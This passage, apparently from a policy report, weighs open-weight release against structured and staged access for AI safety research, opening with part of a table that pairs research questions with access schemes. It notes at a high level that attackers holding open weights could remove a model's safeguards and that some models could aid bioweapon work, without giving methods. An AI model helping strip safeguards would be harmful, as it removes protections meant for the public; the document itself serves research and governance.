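| Can attackers remove an open model's safeguards? | Full access for auditors before release, then open weights | Attackers will have the weights too |
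| How does a closed model respond to certain requests? | An API with a fixed version of the model | Researchers need only the answers |
| Is a particular closed or unreleased system dangerous? | Structured access to the model, its internals and company records | Tests on another model can't settle the question |

Restricting small research suites and their SAEs would greatly hinder researchers and prevent almost no misuse. The decision is harder for leading open-weight models. Structured access could replace open release for much safety research if ordinary university groups could get it, someone other than the developer chose who took part, and old versions stayed available. No scheme described here meets all three conditions. If developers stopped releasing leading models now, most outsiders would lose their only way to study the internals of highly capable systems. That loss may be justified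 for a model that could help novices make biological weapons.

Developers can also combine the two arrangements by giving auditors full access first, then admitting larger groups, and publishing the weights only if no serious problem appears. No developer of the ten model families that Casper and colleagues reviewed in 2026 reported a staged release of this kind.
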